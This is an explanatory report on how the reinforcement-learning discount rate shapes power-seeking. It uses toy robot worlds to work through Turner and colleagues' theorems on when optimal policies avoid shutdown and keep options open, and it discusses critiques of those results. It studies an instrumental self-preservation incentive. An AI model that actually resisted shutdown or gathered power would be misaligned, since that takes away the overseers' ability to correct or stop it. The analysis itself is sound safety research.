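# The discount rate and power-seeking: when optimal policies keep their options open, and what short-sighted training changes

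## What a discount rate is and how it enters the question of power

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a program, called an agent, learns from numerical rewards. The discount rate, usually written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its weight a reward keeps for each step of delay. An agent with γ near 0 acts almost entirely for immediate reward, while one with γ near 1 will give up reward now for more reward much later.

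The discount rate matters for AI safety because of the claim that agents with very different aims would all find it useful to gather resources and stay in operation. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom had argued for this claim informally, and Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, proved mathematical versions of it for idealised agents. Researchers still dispute how much it matters in practice. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concluded that the claim contains at least some truth but might be of limited use for prediction.

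The benefits of resources and survival come later. Money is useless to its owner until it is spent, and an agent that accepts shutdown loses only its future. This raises the practical question of whether an agent that cares little about the future still has a reason to gain resources or avoid shutdown.

### States, actions and rewards

Picture a robot at a charging dock. It can press its own off switch, or it can roll into a hallway that leads on to a workshop and a garden. It cannot wait in the hallway or turn back. Once in the workshop or the garden it stays there, and once off it stays off. The dock, the hallway, the workshop, the garden and "off" are the five *states* of this little world, and the robot's moves are its *actions*. A model that lists the states, the actions and the chances that each action leads to each next state is a Markov decision process, or MDP. (In the robot's world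 every move succeeds, so the chances are all 0 or 1.)

A *reward function* attaches a number to each state, and the robot collects that number at every step it spends there. "Off" has a number like the rest: a robot whose goal is to save electricity might do best there. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. An *optimal policy* earns the most discounted reward, which is the sum

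R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

where R₀ is the reward now, R₁ the reward one step from now, and so on.

Suppose the reward is 0.6 per step in "off", 1 per step in the workshop, and 0 everywhere else. If the robot switches itself off, it collects 0.6 per step from the next step onward, for a discounted total of 0.6γ/(1 − γ). If it heads for the workshop, it collects nothing in the hallway and then 1 per step, for a total of γ²/(1 − γ). The workshop total is larger when γ is above 0.6, so with the same goal, the robot switches itself off at γ = 0.5 and stays on at γ = 0.9. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a similar two-branch example where the better branch changes at γ = 0.5.

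Turner and colleagues hold the states and moves fixed and ask what happens across many different reward functions. In a review of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a forum post that explains the theorems, John Wentworth objected that such a model treats the whole world as a single block. It has no parts, so it has no natural way to represent a "resource" or two agents competing over one. Turner accepted the point. Wentworth did allow that an MDP has structure in time, and the discount rate acts on that structure.

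### How far ahead a given γ reaches

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ). This sum is the usual measure of an agent's *effective horizon*, the stretch of future that carries most of the weight. *POMRL* (2022), a paper on planning with learned models, calls it the "effective planning horizon". Because the weights fade gradually and never reach zero, any single figure for the horizon is a convention, and other papers define it differently. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) counts the steps that hold half the total weight, which is ln 2/ln(1/γ). *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) counts the steps that hold all but a chosen small share of it. With that share at 1%, the three measures compare as follows (fractions of a step rounded up).

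| γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | Steps holding half the weight | Steps holding 99% of the weight | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 7 | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 44 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 | 0.90 |

Raising the discount rate from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the horizon ten times longer, so small changes near 1 matter. How much time the horizon covers also depends on the length of a step. A hundred steps take ten seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second, and more than three months for a program that makes one decision a day. Hutter points out that for every horizon, some task needs a longer one. For example, five steps are enough for tic-tac-toe but far too few for chess.

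*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one mathematical reason to discount: if rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, their discounted sum over an endless future stays finite. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) offers a more concrete reading, in which 1 − γ is the chance that the process ends at any given step, as when a robot breaks down. An agent with γ = 0.99 then values rewards equally whenever they arrive, but faces a 1% risk at every step that the process ends. Its expected remaining life is 100 steps, the same as its effective horizon.

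In this report, "discount rate" always means γ, so a high rate means patience. Economists use the term the other way round, for the percentage by which they mark down the future, so a high rate in economics means impatience. They divide a future value by 1 plus the rate for each period of delay, so a rate of 5% corresponds to γ of about 0.95, and a rate of 100% to γ = 0.5. Economists and many computer scientists call γ the discount *factor*, but Turner calls it the rate. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, Turner spoke of "really high discount rates" when describing agents that care a good deal about future reward.

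### The two ends of the scale

When γ is exactly 0, the robot's choice makes no difference, because only the reward for its current state counts. Turner and colleagues therefore work with the limit as γ shrinks towards 0. In this *greedy limit*, the agent takes the action whose next state has the highest reward, and later rewards only break ties. At the dock, the robot compares the reward for "off" with the reward for the hallway. Rewards beyond the hallway matter only if those two are equal, which almost never happens.

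The other end is the *average-reward limit*, γ = 1, where only the long-run average reward per step counts. Now the hallway's own reward drops out, because the robot spends a single step there, and the choice is between "off", the workshop and the garden for good. Anything that happens in a finite stretch of time has no effect on such an agent. Hutter shows how odd this can become. Suppose that an agent can claim one reward whenever it likes, and that the reward creeps up towards 1 the longer it waits. For any fixed lifespan the best plan is to claim at the last moment. Let the lifespan grow without limit and the agent waits for ever and earns nothing. (The example needs infinitely many states, which the finite models in the power-seeking theorems exclude.)

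Extreme patience can be defined slightly differently, by raising γ towards 1 until the optimal policy stops changing. The result is a *Blackwell-optimal policy*. It also maximises the long-run average reward, but when policies tie on that average, this criterion selects the one with better rewards along the way.

### Measuring power and counting goals

By power Turner means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The French *pouvoir*, Turner noted on AXRP, is both the noun "power" and the verb "to be able to". To turn this into a number for a given state, draw a reward function at random, work out the most discounted reward that an agent could earn from that state, and average the result over many draws. Then make two adjustments. Subtract the reward of the state itself, which the agent receives whatever it does, and rescale so that figures for different values of γ are comparable.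 Turner and colleagues write the result in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × (V\*avg(s, γ) − E[X])

Here V\*avg(s, γ) is the average best value attainable from state s, and E[X] is the average reward of a single state.

In the simplest case, each state's reward is an independent draw between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, so E[X] is 1/2. "Off" then has a POWER of 1/2, the lowest possible, because an agent with no choices gets whatever reward is drawn. The hallway has a POWER of 2/3, because from there the robot can pick the better of two rooms, and the better of two such draws averages 2/3.

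The discount rate γ can determine which of two states has more POWER when the one with more options also involves a delay. Turner and colleagues compare a state that offers two permanent destinations at once with a state that offers three, but only after one forced step. The first has a POWER of 2/3 at every γ. The second has a POWER of 1/2 + γ/4, which is smaller than 2/3 when γ is below 2/3 and larger when γ is above it.

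POWER describes positions. The corresponding quantity for behaviour is *optimality probability*, the share of reward functions, under a given distribution, for which an action is the best one. With uniform random rewards, the robot at the dock leaves for the hallway under half of all reward functions in the greedy limit, since the hallway and "off" are equally likely to have the higher reward. In the average-reward limit it leaves under two thirds of them, since two of the three places where it could end up lie beyond the hallway. In this small world, extreme short-sightedness removes the bias against shutdown but does not make the robot favour shutdown.

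The two measures can rank the same choices differently. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a follow-up post of December 2019, Turner imagines a student who can go to college, which opens two careers, or to trade school, which opens a third and still allows college afterwards. Trade school gives more power because all three careers remain open. But if every way of rewarding the careers is equally likely, going straight to college is best for two thirds of goals, because trade school would be a detour.

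Both measures, as described so far, depend on how one draws the reward functions. Later versions of the paper avoid this by counting variants of a single reward function, formed by swapping which states get which rewards in every possible way. A claim about *most reward functions* then means that, whichever reward function one starts from, one action is better than the other under at least half of the variants that don't tie.

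In a simple case, one of the robot's five states has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, which gives five possible reward functions. The off switch is better when the reward is on "off", leaving is better when it is on the hallway, the workshop or the garden, and the two actions tie when it is on the dock. So leaving is better for three reward functions and the off switch for one. This holds at every γ strictly between 0 and 1, even at 0.01, because a heavily discounted reward is still worth more than none. A low discount rate can change the choice only when a nearer reward competes with a later one. This count covers a single family of reward functions, and a theorem about "most" reward functions has to cover every family.

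The count gives every version of the reward function equal weight. Turner and colleagues caution that real designers don't choose reward functions that way, because they try to write good ones. A majority of versions therefore reflects the structure of the environment, and it is not the probability that a particular AI system will resist shutdown.

### Two meanings of "farsighted"

The word "farsightedness" has caused confusion since the first discussions of this work, because it can mean either how much an agent values later reward, which is γ, or how many steps ahead it can compute. Turner separates the two meanings in replies to readers of *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*. The theorems concern the first, and they assume that the agent finds the optimal policy, however long the calculation takes.

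The difference matters because the two kinds of short sight can have opposite effects on the incentive to gain power. An agent with a low γ has less reason to build up resources for later, but an agent that values the distant future and can search only a few steps ahead may have more reason to. Turner agreed that gaining power is a good heuristic for such an agent. A chess program that cannot search as far as checkmate, for example, does well to win pieces. A system's shallow planning is therefore not evidence that it lacks an incentive to gain power.

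Engineers also set the two separately. *POMRL* distinguishes the γ used to evaluate an agent from the γ the agent plans with, and finds that a planning γ below the evaluation γ can give better results while the agent's model of the world is based on little data. The γ in a planner's code may therefore understate how much weight the system's objective gives to later rewards. For tasks with a fixed end and no discounting, *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) describes an "effective planning window", the fewest steps of lookahead needed to choose optimally. The "effective horizon" in its title is a related measure of lookahead and has nothing to do with 1/(1 − γ).

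The power-seeking paper first appeared in December 2019 as *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, where "farsighted" meant having a high γ. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) later dropped the word and published the paper at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, as *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

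## Calculating how many goals favour staying switched on

The power-seeking theorems establish that, in certain environments, most goals favour keeping options open, but not how large that majority is at a given discount rate. In a small enough world, one can calculate its exact size and see how fast the bias against shutdown fades as an agent becomes more short-sighted.

The robot starts at its dock again, but the hallway is now a longer corridor with more rooms at the end. If the robot leaves, it passes through ℓ corridor states, one per step, and then chooses one of n rooms to stay in permanently. The off switch works as before, and the rewards are again independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

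### Deriving the formula

Write X for the reward of "off", Y₁ to Y_ℓ for the rewards along the corridor, and M for the highest reward among the n rooms. The dock's own reward is the same either way, so it drops out. The two discounted totals are:

- switching off: γX + γ²X + γ³X + … = γX/(1 − γ)
- leaving: γY₁ + γ²Y₂ + … + γ^ℓ Y_ℓ + γ^(ℓ+1) M/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both by (1 − γ)/γ does not change which is larger. The total for switching off becomes X, and the total for leaving becomes

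W = (1 − γ)(Y₁ + γY₂ + … + γ^(ℓ−1) Y_ℓ) + γ^ℓ M.

The weights in W add up to 1, so W is a weighted average of rewards and lies between 0 and 1. The corridor has a total weight of 1 − γ^ℓ and the best room has a weight of γ^ℓ.

Leaving is better when X is less than W. Since X is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls below W is W itself: if W is 0.7, the chance is 70%. The share of reward functions that favour leaving is therefore the average value of W. A corridor state's reward averages 1/2, and the best of n uniform draws averages n/(n + 1), which gives

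share that favour staying on = (1 − γ^ℓ)/2 + γ^ℓ · n/(n + 1).

In the robot's original world, which has one corridor state and two rooms, the formula reduces to (3 + γ)/6. As before, this rises from a half in the greedy limit to two thirds in the average-reward limit. Turner (2022), in the doctoral dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, reports that in a world of the same shape the immediate dead end is optimal with probability (3 − γ)/6 and each of the two later destinations with probability (3 + γ)/12. The probabilities for the two later destinations add up to (3 + γ)/6.

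With one corridor state and ten rooms, the share is 0.50 in the greedy limit, 0.70 at γ = 0.5, 0.87 at γ = 0.9, 0.905 at γ = 0.99 and 10/11, or about 0.909, in the average-reward limit. The same 10/11 appears in the first version of the power-seeking paper, *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (2019). Turner, Smith and colleagues use a grid of eleven states, one of which represents shutdown, and the agent can stay in any of them. Their Theorem 50, which applies only in the limit as γ approaches 1, implies that 10/11 of reward functions have Blackwell-optimal policies that avoid the shutdown state. They add that if the agent will end up in that state unless it acts to prevent this, the fraction is the same "no matter how complex the preventative action".

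That is correct in the limit as γ approaches 1, where a detour of any finite length makes no difference. At any γ below 1, the time a complex preventive action takes reduces the share of goals that favour staying switched on.

### What a delay does to the share

The formula can also be written as a half plus an excess:

share that favour staying on = 1/2 + γ^ℓ · (n − 1)/(2(n + 1)).

The number of rooms sets the largest possible excess, and the delay multiplies it by γ^ℓ. With ten rooms, the shares are as follows.

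| Corridor states, ℓ | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.905 | 0.909 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.905 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Similar figures recur along the diagonals because the share of the excess that remains depends on the length of the delay relative to the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). About 90% remains when the delay is a tenth of the horizon, a little over a third when the two are equal, and about 5% when the delay is three times the horizon. At γ = 0.99, the excess halves with every 69 steps of delay, and the first 69 steps also carry half the total weight given to the future.

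However many rooms there are, the share of goals that favour staying on remains below (1 + γ^ℓ)/2. For a corridor of 100 states, that limit is 0.68 at γ = 0.99 and 0.50001 at γ = 0.9. An agent with γ = 0.9 therefore has almost no general reason to stay on for options that open 100 steps later, even if there are millions of them.

POWER fades in the same way. Proposition 21 of the 2019 paper, which Turner and colleagues label "Delay decreases power", covers a state s₀ from which the agent must take ℓ forced steps to reach s_ℓ:

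POWER(s₀, γ) = (1 − γ^ℓ) × E[X] + γ^ℓ × POWER(s_ℓ, γ).

The proposition mixes E[X], the least possible power, with the power that awaits at the end of the delay, and γ^ℓ sets the proportions. In the robot's world, the last corridor state has a POWER of n/(n + 1), so the right-hand side is exactly the share calculated above. In other words, the share of goals that favour leaving equals the POWER that the dock would have without its off switch. (The two numbers coincide because the rewards are uniform. With other distributions they generally differ.)

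Even when the share is one half, a short-sighted robot has a definite preference about shutdown for almost every reward function, but that preference depends on the next few steps rather than on the rooms. Suppose the corridor's average reward is 0.8 per step instead of 0.5. With γ = 0.9 and 100 corridor states, leaving is then better for 80% of reward functions. If the average is 0.2, leaving is better for only 20%. A low discount rate removes the incentive that comes from distant options, but not any incentive that comes from what the agent gains by staying on for the next few steps.

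### How the length of a step changes the answer

The time a horizon covers depends on the length of a step, so γ has to change when the step length does. If γ is the rate for one unit of time, a step of length δ needs a rate of γ^δ, as *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (2021) sets out. A rate of 0.99 per second is about 0.999 per tenth of a second and 0.55 per minute. If an engineer makes a robot act ten times a second instead of once and leaves γ at 0.99, its horizon falls from 100 seconds to 10. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) rescales γ this way even in its otherwise unadjusted comparison runs, "to prevent unfair shortsightedness".

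Another method starts from the horizon T, the length of time the agent should take into account, and sets γ = 1 − δ/T. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), which is about controlling a type of rocket engine, uses this rule. In one of its set-ups, steps of 10 time units and a horizon of 100 give γ = 0.9. The two rules nearly agree when steps are short compared with the horizon, but when a single step is as long as the horizon, the power rule gives about 0.37 and the subtraction rule gives 0, which makes the agent completely short-sighted.

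*An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the usual discounting formula gives full weight to the first reward after an action, although that reward arrives one step later. With a fixed step length, this scales the value of every option equally and changes no decision, but the size of the error depends on the step length.

A discount rate close to 1 can make an agent look more farsighted than it is if each step is short. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a system learned to play a team video game with γ = 0.9993. Each step lasted 0.133 seconds, so the horizon was only about three minutes. When training resumed with longer horizons, up to 6 to 12 minutes, the system won more often, though each further increase helped less.

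The next table applies γ = 0.99 to three lengths of time step. The last column gives the share of reward functions that favour staying on when ten permanent options open after a one-day delay.

| γ = 0.99 for each … | Effective horizon | Equivalent γ per day | Share that favour staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| word, at ten words a second | 10 seconds | practically 0 | 0.50 |
| action, at one a minute | 100 minutes | 0.0000005 | 0.50 |
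| day | 100 days | 0.99 | 0.905 |

For language models, the natural step is a token, which is a word or part of a word. With γ = 0.99 per token, a reward at the end of a 1,000-token answer would keep about 0.004% of its value. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training frameworks set γ = 1 per token, and a lower value creates a preference for shorter outputs.

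Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, use that preference on purpose. By discounting only a model's reasoning tokens, they shortened its reasoning substantially without loss of accuracy. They also show that too low a γ can make a quicker but less reliable method the best one. For example, a certain success one step later beats a 90% chance of success now only if γ is above 0.9.

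*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports an effect much like the one in the corridor. When the reward for correct answers had a lower γ, the model quickly gave up on approaches that did not seem to lead immediately to a correct answer.

A single training run can also use two discount rates. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains language-model agents on tasks such as shopping on a simulated website, with γ = 1 per token and γ = 0.95 per turn, where a turn is one complete response. The per-turn rate gives a horizon of 20 turns, however long each response is. Both rates are settings of the training method and do not show how much the trained model itself values later outcomes.

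### Which assumptions carry the result

The long-run figure of 10/11 holds under much weaker assumptions than uniform, independent rewards. "Off" and the ten rooms only have to be interchangeable and never tie, because each of the eleven is then equally likely to be the best. Tarsney uses a symmetry condition of this kind to represent ignorance about an agent's final goals.

At intermediate discount rates, the distribution of rewards matters more. Suppose high rewards are more common than low ones, so that the chance of a reward below x is x² instead of x. With ten rooms, one corridor state and γ = 0.5, the share of goals that favour staying on falls from 0.70 to 0.67, while both limits stay the same. If every reward is either 0 or 1, γ has no effect between the limits. For the two-room world with these rewards, Turner splits ties evenly and calculates that "off" is optimal with probability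 10/24, which leaves 14/24 for staying on.

The majority can reverse, so that more reward functions favour switching off than staying on. Assigning the rewards 1, 0.99, 0.96, 0.9 and 0 to the five states of the original two-room world in every possible order gives 120 reward functions. Staying on is better for 80 of them in the average-reward limit, but switching off is better for 70 at γ = 0.5. When most rewards are high and one is very low, leaving exposes the robot to a bad hallway, which counts for half of the total at γ = 0.5. The formula never gives a share below one half, but this holds for uniform rewards, not in general.

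The example also assumes perfect optimisation, since the term n/(n + 1) depends on the robot finding the best room. A robot that picked a room at random would gain nothing from having a choice, and the share would be one half at every γ. A robot that could compare only two of the ten rooms would behave as if n were 2.

Leaving is also free, which is unlikely if people are trying to switch the agent off. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an agent that pays a cost at once to escape the risk of shutdown and secure a stream of later rewards. If γ is small, that stream is worth little. The same effect is easy to calculate for the robot. Suppose that leaving has a one-off cost, at the next step, equal to the highest possible reward for a single step. With ten rooms and one corridor state, the share falls from 0.70 to 0.21 at γ = 0.5,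 from 0.87 to 0.77 at γ = 0.9, and only from 0.905 to 0.895 at γ = 0.99. A modest cost can therefore deter most short-sighted agents and hardly any farsighted ones. (The robot also has an endless future, and a fixed end date would change these sums.)

The most questionable input is n, the number of options. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the same method of counting, most reward functions would then favour going there. In the average-reward limit, ten dream states would cut the share of reward functions that favour the ten rooms from 10/11 to 1/2, and ninety would cut it to 1/10.

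Thorstad argues that this creates a dilemma. If the count predicts behaviour, designers could remove the danger by offering agents a Dreamland. If it doesn't, because a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, then it also means little that shutdown is a single state. The second option seems more plausible. In that case, n should count only outcomes that the agent values differently, and the same applies to the rooms. If all ten rooms always had the same reward, n would in effect be 1 and the share would be one half at every discount rate. You can't tell from the diagram of states and moves how many outcomes differ in this sense, so anyone using the formula has to argue for a value of n.

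Thorstad also objects to applying results about random goals to real agents. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her was not equally likely to have the opposite preference, and adding more crimes to the list of options would not make that person more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues don't expect goals to be chosen at random either. They concluded that designers should have a specific reason to believe that their chosen reward function will not lead an agent to resist shutdown. The formula does not provide such a reason even when it gives a share of one half, because half of all reward functions would still favour staying on.

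## Where the preferred action changes as the agent looks further ahead

The share of goals that favour staying on rises with γ because, for some goals, the best action switches from shutting down to staying on. For a robot that earns 0.6 per step in "off" and 1 per step in the workshop, the switch happens at γ = 0.6. Turner and colleagues call this an *optimal policy shift*, meaning a value of γ at which the set of best policies for a fixed reward function changes.

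In the robot's original world, let X be the reward for "off", Y for the hallway and M for the better room. Leaving is better when (1 − γ)Y + γM is greater than X. As γ rises from 0 to 1, this sum moves in a straight line from Y to M, so it can cross X at most once, and only if X lies between Y and M.

With uniform, independent rewards, the preferred action changes as γ rises for one third of goals. The robot changes from switching off to leaving for a quarter of all goals, and from leaving to switching off for one in twelve. The share of goals that favour staying on therefore rises by one sixth, from a half to two thirds. In the one-in-twelve case, the hallway is better than being off but both rooms are worse, so a short-sighted robot leaves for the hallway, while a farsighted one switches off to avoid spending the rest of its time in a poor room.

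For the other two thirds of goals, the choice is the same at every discount rate. Turner conjectured in the dissertation that if any reward function in an environment has a shift, almost all of them do, but the robot's world is a counterexample.

### What makes a shift possible

A shift needs one course of action that pays more at first and another that pays more later. Theorem 30 of the 2019 power-seeking paper gives the exact condition for worlds without chance. Suppose the agent can move from its current state to either P or Q, and that Q leads in one step to a state T that P does not lead to in one step. Some reward function then has a best action that changes with γ if at least one of these also holds:

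- the agent cannot reach T from its current state in one step;
- the agent can neither stay in P nor move from P to Q in one step.

If no choice of P, Q and T meets the condition, no reward function has a shift at that state.

At the dock, P is "off", Q is the hallway and T is the workshop, which is two steps away, so the first alternative holds. If the dock opened directly into the workshop and the garden, with no hallway between, no goal would have a shift at the dock, because the robot would go to whichever permanent state had the highest reward, however patient it was.

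The second alternative covers cases where every state is close but the agent cannot stay in the best one. Turner and colleagues give P a reward of 1, Q 0.99, T 0.9 and everything else 0. At γ = 0.01, P is better because its immediate reward is slightly higher. At γ = 0.5, Q followed by T is worth 1.44, while P is worth at most 1.33, even if the agent can return to it every second step.

Most maps meet the condition somewhere, but for some goals the preferred action never changes with γ on any map without chance. If a single state has a reward of 1 and all others have 0, the best plan at every γ is to reach that state as fast as possible and stay there or return as often as possible. This can fail when outcomes depend on chance. Turner describes an action that leads to the rewarding state with probability one half. If the alternative reaches the same state for certain but one step later, the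 gamble is better below γ = 0.5 and the slower route is better above it.

### How often two plans can change places

For two fixed policies, the difference between their discounted totals is a ratio of polynomials in γ. Their ranking can reverse only where that difference is zero, and a polynomial has a limited number of zeros. Turner and colleagues show that in a deterministic world with |S| states, the ranking of two policies can reverse at most 2|S| − 2 times. For stochastic worlds, Turner later proved a bound of 2|S| − 1, a slight improvement on an older result by Lippman. The robot has five states, so the bound is eight, although the ranking of switching off and going to the workshop reverses at most once.

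In other worlds, the preferred action can change more than once. In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) prove that, for any even number of chosen discount rates between 0 and 1, one can build a world where the best policy switches back and forth between two policies at those rates. They choose a sequence of rewards whose discounted total, plotted against the discount rate, passes through the chosen points.

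One of their examples has three nonzero rewards. The first option gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. The second gives nothing at first, then 6 one step later and −8 the step after that, for a total of 6γ − 8γ². This is more than 1 only when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2. Below that range, the agent prefers the first option because it discounts the 6 too heavily, and above it, the agent prefers the first option again because it gives more weight to the −8.

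Both options end in the same permanent state with zero reward. If that state stands for shutdown, the agent accepts immediate shutdown at γ = 0.2, delays it at γ = 0.4 and accepts it again at γ = 0.6. An agent's behavior at a low and a high discount rate therefore does not determine its behavior in between.

### Where the switching stops

The policies that matter here always take the same action in the same state, and a finite world has finitely many of them. For any fixed reward function, two such policies swap rank only finitely many times as γ rises toward 1, so the ranking stops changing at some γ below 1. David Blackwell proved this in 1962, and the policies that are optimal from that γ onward are called Blackwell-optimal.

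Grand-Clément and Petrik distinguish the threshold above which a Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal from the *Blackwell discount factor*, the threshold above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. The two differ if their example has a third option worth (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ², which equals 1 at γ = 3/4 and is lower everywhere else. Taking the immediate reward of 1 is then optimal at every γ from 1/2 upward, but the third option is equally good at γ = 3/4. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4, and solving the problem at that value could give a policy that isn't Blackwell-optimal, even though it is above 1/2.

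No discount rate below 1 is high enough to settle the preferred action for every goal. If the workshop has a reward of 1, the hallway and the garden 0, and "off" some number x below 1, the robot changes from switching off to leaving at γ = x. So however close γ is to 1, the preferred action has yet to change for goals with x between γ and 1. Goals with a change still to come are rare when γ is high. With uniform rewards in the two-room world, their share is (1 − γ)/3, which is 3.3% at γ = 0.9 and 0.33% at γ = 0.99. A result about the limit as γ approaches 1 can therefore describe most goals well at a realistic discount rate and still be wrong about a particular one.

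A general bound requires restricting the rewards, for instance to whole numbers of limited size. Grand-Clément and Petrik proved the first upper bound on the Blackwell discount factor that needs no assumption about how the states connect, but it can be extremely loose. Multiplying the robot's rewards of 0.6 and 1 by 5 turns them into whole numbers, 3 and 5, without changing any decision. For these rewards, their formula gives an upper bound of about 1 − 10⁻⁴⁹ on the threshold, whose true value is 0.6.

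*Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025) reduced the earlier bound on the logarithm of the effective horizon by a factor that grows with the number of states. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) gives the sharpest bounds. It is enough to compare policies that differ in a single state, which gives much simpler polynomials than comparing every pair of policies, as earlier work did.

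The improvement is large even for the robot. Allamigeon and colleagues work with ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, which is an interest rate in the economist's sense. Their theorem implies that the threshold value of ρ solves a polynomial equation with integer coefficients no larger than 200. A classical bound due to Cauchy shows that any positive solution is at least 1/201, so the Blackwell discount factor is at most 201/202, or about 0.995. This bound is still well above 0.6, but an engineer could use a discount factor that high.

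In some worlds the true threshold is close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues construct one where an agent can either do nothing or give up some reward for a small chance of a permanent gain. Suppose each attempt lowers the agent's reward by 1 and must pass five stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of success, and failure at any stage sends the agent back to the start. Success brings a reward of 1 per step forever. Trying becomes worthwhile only when the effective horizon is longer than about 100,000 steps, although the world has just six states. More generally, when chance is involved, the horizon needed can grow in proportion to 2^(|S|/3), doubling with every three states added.

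A large world can therefore contain plans that only an extremely patient agent would adopt, and observing the agent at γ = 0.99 would not reveal them. The long shot also shows that a plan can require a long horizon because it is unlikely to succeed, not just because its reward is far away.

### When short-term and long-term power conflict

The ranking of states by POWER can also reverse as γ changes, as in the earlier comparison between a state that offers two permanent destinations immediately and one that offers three after a delay. A more balanced fork separates short-term choice from long-term choice.

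Suppose an agent must go to A or B. From A, it can immediately choose among three states, but it spends only one step in the state it chooses, and all three lead to the same permanent end state. From B, it must first spend one step in a particular state, but it can then choose among three permanent end states.

With uniform rewards, the best of three draws averages 3/4 and a single draw averages 1/2. In the POWER of A or B, the next step has a weight of 1 − γ and everything after it has a weight of γ. So

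POWER(A) = (1 − γ) × 3/4 + γ × 1/2 = 3/4 − γ/4

POWER(B) = (1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4 = 1/2 + γ/4.

The two are equal at γ = 1/2. The last column of the table gives the share of reward functions for which going to A is better, assuming that A and B themselves have the same reward.

| γ | POWER of A | POWER of B | Share of goals for which A is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy limit | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
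| 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Average-reward limit | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

(If the rewards of A and B are random too, they decide the matter in the greedy limit, and each branch is better for half of all goals.)

A short-sighted agent in this world still tends to seek options, but it seeks the ones it can use soon. Turner draws the same distinction in the dissertation, suggesting that greedier policies might tend to accumulate short-term POWER and Blackwell-optimal policies long-term POWER. Two propositions describe the extremes. In the greedy limit, if each action has only one possible result, the action that gains the most POWER leads to the state with the most possible next states. In the average-reward limit, if the agent can stay where it is, no action gains more POWER than staying. This is because delay does not reduce a reward's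 value at γ = 1, so any option that would be available after a move is already available now.

The second proposition means that an agent at γ = 1 cannot expect any action to increase its POWER. It can seek power only by avoiding irreversible losses. Gathering resources increases POWER only when γ is below 1, because the agent then benefits from having them sooner.

Turner also states that the ranking of states by POWER stops changing once γ exceeds some value below 1, much as optimal policies do. The proof is incomplete because it relies on the smoothness of the POWER curves to show that any two cross finitely many times, and smoothness does not guarantee this in general. The dissertation lists a closely related claim as a conjecture.

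### Power on a map

In *Instrumental convergence in single-agent systems* (2022), Edouard Harris and Simon Suo looked for these patterns in gridworlds, small mazes made of square cells. They estimated the POWER of each cell from randomly drawn reward functions, with γ ranging from 0.01 to 0.99. Many cells at local junctions had high POWER when γ was low, but the highest POWER was concentrated in a few central cells when γ was high.

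The propositions above explain what happens when γ is low. Suppose the agent can stay in its cell or move to a neighbouring one, and rewards are uniformly distributed. As γ approaches 0, the POWER of an open cell with four neighbours approaches 5/6, that of a corner approaches 3/4 and that of a dead end approaches 2/3. In this limit, POWER depends only on the number of neighbours, so cells with the same number have equal POWER wherever they are on the map. When γ is high, POWER depends on how quickly the agent can reach the best cell on the whole map, and only a few cells are close to all the others.

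Those central cells have only a small advantage, though. If an agent can move from either of two cells to the other in one step, and rewards range from 0 to 1, Turner and colleagues show that the cells' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, or 0.01 at γ = 0.99. Turner proves that at γ = 1, all states have equal POWER in any world where the agent can get from every state to every other.

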